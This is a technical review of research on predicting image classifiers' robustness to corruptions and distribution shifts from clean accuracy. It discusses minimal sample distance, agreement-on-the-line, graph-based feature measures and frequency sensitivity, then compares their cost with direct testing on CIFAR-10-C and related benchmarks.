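The best layer to tune also depends on the training method. On tissue images from a new hospital, tuning the first layer of a vision transformer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while tuning the output layer raised it to 90.1%. With a different optimizer, the untuned network already scored 96.2%, and the two options reached 96.9% and 96.7%.

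*On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) had already described tuning the first few layers on blurred and noisy images as a more practical alternative to retraining the whole network. The buyer with a cheap camera could try the same thing. Lee and colleagues gained about 30 points on severe corruptions with 1,000 labelled images, so half a point of clean accuracy seems unimportant by comparison.

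### Is it the classes or the retraining?

Earlier experiments suggest that the classes matter more than retraining does. In Kornblith and colleagues' study of loss functions, the features best for new classes were the worst for relearning the old ones. Both tests trained a new output layer, so retraining alone can't explain the reversal.

Clean accuracy became a better predictor of accuracy on noisy images after Kim and colleagues adapted only the output layer. So changing that layer doesn't have to weaken the link between the two accuracies when the classes stay the same.

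Neither experiment fully covers the missing combination, because Kornblith and colleagues used clean images and Kim and colleagues didn't train a new output layer with labels. Retraining could also have a different effect in networks that vary only in learning rate and weight decay, like those in the sweep.

Testing new classes with the original output layer is harder. *BREEDS* (2020) comes closest, with benchmarks that keep the same labels but change the objects under them. For example, a network might learn "vegetable" from some kinds of vegetable and then be tested on others. The original output layer can still give a right answer, so researchers can score the network without retraining it.

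On these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy before the shift also tended to do better after it. Clean accuracy can therefore still be useful when the objects are unfamiliar, though the correlation may be weaker among networks as similar as those in the sweep. Retraining the output layer on the new objects raised accuracy significantly, but it may not be the best option. On Living-17, a benchmark of this type with 17 kinds of animal, Lee and colleagues raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 65.6% to 72.6% by tuning the output layer and to 86.1% by tuning a middle block.

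### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would test the same networks on old and new classes, and with the original output layer and a new one. CIFAR-100 would suit this well because its 100 classes come in 20 groups of five, such as bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves.

A researcher could train networks on three classes from each group, such as bears, lions and wolves, using only the 20 group labels. The other two classes, here leopards and tigers, would stay out of training. The networks would then face these tests:

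| Test images | What the network must name | Original output layer | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears, lions and wolves, corrupted | The group | Possible | Possible |
| Leopards and tigers, clean | The group | Possible | Possible |
| Leopards and tigers, clean | The exact class | Impossible | Possible |

For each test, the researcher would calculate the correlation between its results and clean accuracy across the networks. If retraining weakens this correlation, it should be lower with a new output layer in both of the first two rows. If unfamiliar objects weaken it, the correlation should be low for leopards and tigers even with the original output layer. If discarded features weaken it, the correlation should drop mainly in the last row, where the network has to tell leopards from tigers, a distinction it never needed in training.

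Each new output layer should get the same number of labelled images, because a layer trained on more labels can make better use of weak features. For the corrupted test, the layer should learn from corrupted copies of photographs that aren't in the test set. The networks should include some trained with SGD and some with AdamW, since the correlation for new classes often changed sign between them. Reporting each severity separately would show whether the link with clean accuracy weakens as severity increases, as expected from the argument about zero severity.

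Training ten sets of 48 networks would take a modest amount of computing, roughly 480 to 1,440 hours on one graphics processor, because Chou and colleagues needed 1 to 3 hours for each network. A partial test would take less computing because it needs no new networks. A researcher could run the corruption programs on the training images, then use the corrupted images to train a new output layer for each CIFAR-10 network from the sweep. If clean accuracy still predicted accuracy on corrupted images about as well as before, retraining alone couldn't explain why clean accuracy was such a poor predictor on CIFAR-100.

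## What predicts corruption robustness better than clean accuracy?

Clean accuracy was the best predictor of corruption robustness among the measures that Chou and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10-C, all of which use only the trained network and clean images. Someone who also knows how the training images were altered, or who has some unlabelled corrupted images, may be able to predict robustness better.

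### Knowing the training recipe

A network tends to do better on a corruption if some of its training images looked like the corrupted ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, still gave much better results than ordinary training, while colour changes did not help. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaying shifted copies makes an image look blurred.

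To put a number on this similarity, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with default augmentation only and recorded how each transformation $t$ changes its features $\hat f$, averaged over a set of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if they change the features in a similar way. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between a training recipe and a corruption is

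$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations from the recipe, and the second term averages 100 random versions of the corruption. MSD is the distance from the corruption to the closest augmentation in the sample. If the sample had only four augmentations, at distances of 1, 9, 9 and 9, the MSD would be 1.

The formula uses the closest augmentation because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it.

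They then trained one network design with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, MSD and error had a rank correlation (which compares orderings instead of values) above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.83 for defocus blur and 0.76 for Gaussian noise, but only 0.35 for pixellation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

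In Miller and colleagues' models, clean accuracy closely predicted accuracy under brightness changes but only loosely predicted it under Gaussian noise. MSD shows the opposite pattern, so the two measures may work best together. But the two studies used very different sets of networks, and Mintun and colleagues didn't report how well clean accuracy predicted corruption error for their networks, so they haven't shown that MSD is the better predictor.

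### New corruptions in CIFAR-10-C-bar

If a recipe does well on CIFAR-10-C because its augmentations resemble those corruptions, it should do worse on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in CIFAR-10-C in feature space. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10-C-bar, has blue and brown noise, checkerboards, lines, ripples, sparkles, inverse sparkles, circular motion blur, a pinch-and-twirl distortion and chromatic aberration, which separates the colours at edges. The researchers chose severities to make the new set about as hard as CIFAR-10-C for a network with ordinary training.

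| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C-bar | Share of the improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

AutoAugment uses combinations of image changes that a search found to improve clean accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a square part of each image. Patch Gaussian does better than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but worse on the new corruptions. Among the new corruptions, it cuts the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0% but raises the error on chromatic aberration from 42.9% to 59.5%.

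The new set isn't entirely unfamiliar. Mintun and colleagues concede that its blue noise resembles impulse noise, a similarity their measure may have missed. They also tested five ImageNet networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. These showed no consistent drop on the ImageNet version of the new set, so its corruptions are probably not just harder in general.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions. With some exceptions, the networks became robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. Rusak and colleagues got better results with carefully tuned noise, so the strength of the training noise may matter as well as its type. For a buyer, noise in the training recipe is a good sign if the camera will work in poor light, but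 it is much weaker evidence that the model will cope with an out-of-focus lens.

Taori and colleagues also define effective robustness, which is useful for judging any rival to clean accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy. If ordinary networks with 94% clean accuracy get 70% of noisy images right, and another network with the same clean accuracy gets 78%, its effective robustness $\rho$ is 8 points. A measure adds information beyond clean accuracy only if it helps predict $\rho$. A measure that simply rises with clean accuracy can correlate strongly with accuracy on corrupted images without adding any information.

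### Agreement on unlabelled images

A buyer may have many photographs from the new camera but no labels for them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy on such images from agreement, the share of images that two networks classify the same way.

When the clean and shifted accuracies of many neural networks lie close to a line on the probit scale, Baek and colleagues found that the clean and shifted agreements of pairs of networks lie close to nearly the same line. For fog in CIFAR-10-C, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and the agreement line has 0.870 and −0.239. Their simpler procedure, ALine-S, uses the second line in place of the first:

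1. Measure each network's clean accuracy on labelled images.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on clean images and on corrupted images.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. Estimate each network's corrupted accuracy from $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}) + b$.

For the buyer's networks, with clean accuracies of 94.1% and 94.6%, the agreement line gives 86.9% and 87.7% in fog. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, gives 85.9% and 86.7%. The buyer can therefore use ALine-S to get a rough estimate of how much accuracy the networks will lose in fog. It can't improve on clean accuracy for choosing between them, because when the slope is positive, the network with higher clean accuracy always gets the higher estimate.

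The second procedure, ALine-D, can change the order, because it also uses the agreements of each particular pair. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two networks' clean accuracies on the probit scale, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their unknown corrupted accuracies, then

$$\frac{u_1 + u_2}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}) + a\left(\frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\mathrm{clean}})\right)$$

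Three networks form three pairs, enough to solve for three unknowns. Suppose the right-hand side is 1.0 for networks A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. The solution is 1.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C, which correspond to accuracies of 86%, 82% and 76%. Even if all three had the same clean accuracy, A could get the highest estimate by agreeing with the other two more often on corrupted images.

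Baek and colleagues compared both procedures with several others, including Average Threshold Confidence (ATC), which needs only one network. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of clean images above it equals the network's clean accuracy. It then counts the share of corrupted images above the same threshold. The table gives the mean error of the estimates in percentage points:

| Shift | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
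|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (CIFAR-10-C) | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Snow (CIFAR-10-C) | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Saturation (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| New hospital (Camelyon17) | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

In Miller and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy was already a good predictor of accuracy on fog, snow and saturation, so these results don't show that agreement helps where clean accuracy predicts poorly. Baek and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of one ResNet-18 on every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the true accuracies. This is good evidence that ALine-D can distinguish a mild corruption from a severe one, but it doesn't test whether the method can identify the better of two networks.

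The method applies one slope and one intercept to every network, so it works poorly when the networks' accuracies don't fall close to a line, as on the new hospital's tissue images. The agreements scatter on those images too, with an $R^2$ of 0.23 compared with 0.26 for the accuracies, so a user can detect the problem without labels. This also holds for noise, since the agreement trend was weaker for ordinary Gaussian noise than for noise with the same covariance as the images. Adapting the networks first may help, as recalculating batch-normalization statistics did for the accuracy line.

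Agreement can also be high when accuracy is low. Two networks that label every noisy image "frog" agree perfectly but get only 10% of CIFAR-10 right. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and they found that the two lines generally don't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

### Graphs of clean features

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* proposes measures that need only labelled clean images. The experiments compare checkpoints saved during training. For each class, the method treats every image's features as a point and joins two points if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. It then computes two properties of the resulting graph:

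- Torsion is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are joined and how strongly. It is higher when there are many alternative routes through the graph.
- Curvature compares the distance $d$ between two joined points with the average distance $W$ needed to move one point's neighbours onto the other's. It equals $1 - W/d$, so it is positive when the neighbourhoods are closer together than the points themselves.

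Checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature tended to have higher accuracy after a shift. Two much simpler measures did as well or better:

| Measure | Rank correlation with shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Torsion | −0.88 |
| Curvature | +0.68 |
| Feature norm (the length of the feature vectors) | −0.91 |
| Anisotropy (how much the features favour a few directions) | +0.93 |

These figures probably don't describe corrupted images. The published table doesn't name a shift, but the accompanying text refers to "CIFAR-family shifts" and plots torsion against accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new clean photographs. A separate chart for CIFAR-10-C shows both correlations growing stronger from severity 1 to 5. The table's rows may also cover different checkpoints, since the published p-values are consistent with about 20 checkpoints for curvature and about 45 for torsion.

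A bigger problem is that the table has no row for clean accuracy. Early in training, a network makes more mistakes on both clean and shifted images, so almost any measure that changes steadily during training will correlate with shifted accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest torsion gave epoch 199, which had the best shifted accuracy (89.75%), but this was also the last checkpoint listed, so choosing the last checkpoint would have worked equally well. Choosing by curvature gave epoch 60, with a shifted accuracy of 71.25%.

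Some evidence suggests that the graph measures reflect real structure. Their correlations collapsed or reversed when the researchers shuffled the class labels or the features. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, where the best checkpoint came from epoch 40, selecting by either torsion or curvature gave a checkpoint within 0.6 points of the best. But class structure also develops during training, so the shuffling doesn't show whether the measures track robustness or training progress.

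Chou and colleagues found that the link between compressed features and poor transfer did not extend to corruptions. Both findings can be right. Chou and colleagues compared finished networks with training accuracies above 99%, so training progress could explain little of the difference between the networks. A fairer test of the graph measures would use finished networks with similar clean accuracy, or check whether the measures predict effective robustness.

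### Sensitivity to changes in frequency

*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared clean accuracy with other possible predictors of robustness on the same networks. Its new measures use the waves that make up an image, each of which has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phases carry most of what people recognize in a picture. The researchers replaced the amplitudes of one clean image with those of another over 100 steps, keeping the phases fixed, and tracked how a network's predictions changed. They did the same with phases while keeping the amplitudes fixed.

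Two measures summarize each path. Consistent distance is the first step at which the network's prediction changes. The high-frequency fraction measures how rapidly the predictions fluctuate along the path. When only the amplitudes change, a robust network should keep its prediction for longer, and its predictions should fluctuate less.

For CIFAR-10, they tested three network designs after pruning, which removed between 50% and 95% of the weights. The fit between clean accuracy and corrupted accuracy depended heavily on the training images. These are $R^2$ values, averaged over the three designs:

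| Test corruption | Trained without augmentation | Trained with AugMix | Trained with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Defocus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Pixellation | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Without augmentation, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse on images with Gaussian noise (average slope −1.11). Clean accuracy became a good predictor of performance under Gaussian noise once the networks had trained with such noise. The training recipe therefore helps predict which corruptions a network will handle well and when its clean accuracy is a reliable guide.

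None of the other measures predicted robustness to noise well. For networks trained without augmentation, the highest $R^2$ under Gaussian noise was 0.31, from the Jacobian norm, which measures how much small changes to the pixels alter the output.

The results were better on ImageNet-C. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested 33 versions of CLIP, the vision-language model, along with 28 standard networks and five from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives $R^2$ with corrupted accuracy, using the consistent distance for amplitude paths:

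| Corruption | CLIP: clean accuracy | CLIP: consistent distance | Others: clean accuracy | Others: consistent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Consistent distance beats clean accuracy in every row, though only barely for defocus blur in the non-CLIP networks. It is the most promising of the measures that need only clean images. The 33 CLIP models are not fully independent, because they are all blends of just three pretrained networks with their fine-tuned versions. The choice of summary also matters a lot. For the same paths, the high-frequency fraction had an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for CLIP on these corruptions but at most 0.14 for the other networks. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single measure, including clean accuracy, is consistently best.

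### What a direct test costs

Anyone with labelled clean images can corrupt them and measure corrupted accuracy directly. For small networks like those trained on CIFAR-10, the direct test is often cheaper than the predictions too:

| Method | What it needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sample distance | The training recipe and examples of the corruption | 10 million altered images through one fixed network for each recipe |
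| Agreement | At least three networks or checkpoints, labelled clean images and unlabelled corrupted ones | Each network processes both sets of images once |
| Graph measures | Labelled clean images | 5 to 15 minutes on a fast graphics processor for each checkpoint |
| Amplitude paths | Clean images | 500,000 images through each network |
| Direct test of one corruption at five severities | Labelled clean images and a corruption program | 50,000 images through each network |

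Minimal sample distance can still save work for someone designing a training recipe, because it gives a rough forecast of corruption robustness before any training. A buyer choosing among trained networks has little reason to use it instead of testing them directly on corrupted images.

But simulated noise may not match a real camera's. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to simulated corruptions was weakly correlated with effective robustness to new, unaltered photographs ($r = 0.24$). The correlation was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. A buyer who can't simulate the camera's faults should collect real images from it.

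Agreement is more attractive in that case because it needs no labels for the new images, but labelling a few is often practical. If a network's true accuracy is 80%, estimating it from about 500 randomly chosen labelled images gives a mean error of about 1.45 points, the same as ALine-D's in fog. About 35 labelled images would be enough to match ALine-D's error of 5.47 points on the new hospital's images.

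Choosing between two networks can take even less labelling. The buyer could run both on 2,000 photographs from the camera and label only those where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 300, and the first network is right on 160 of these, the second on 100 and neither on 40. The first network's accuracy is then 3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 0.8 points.
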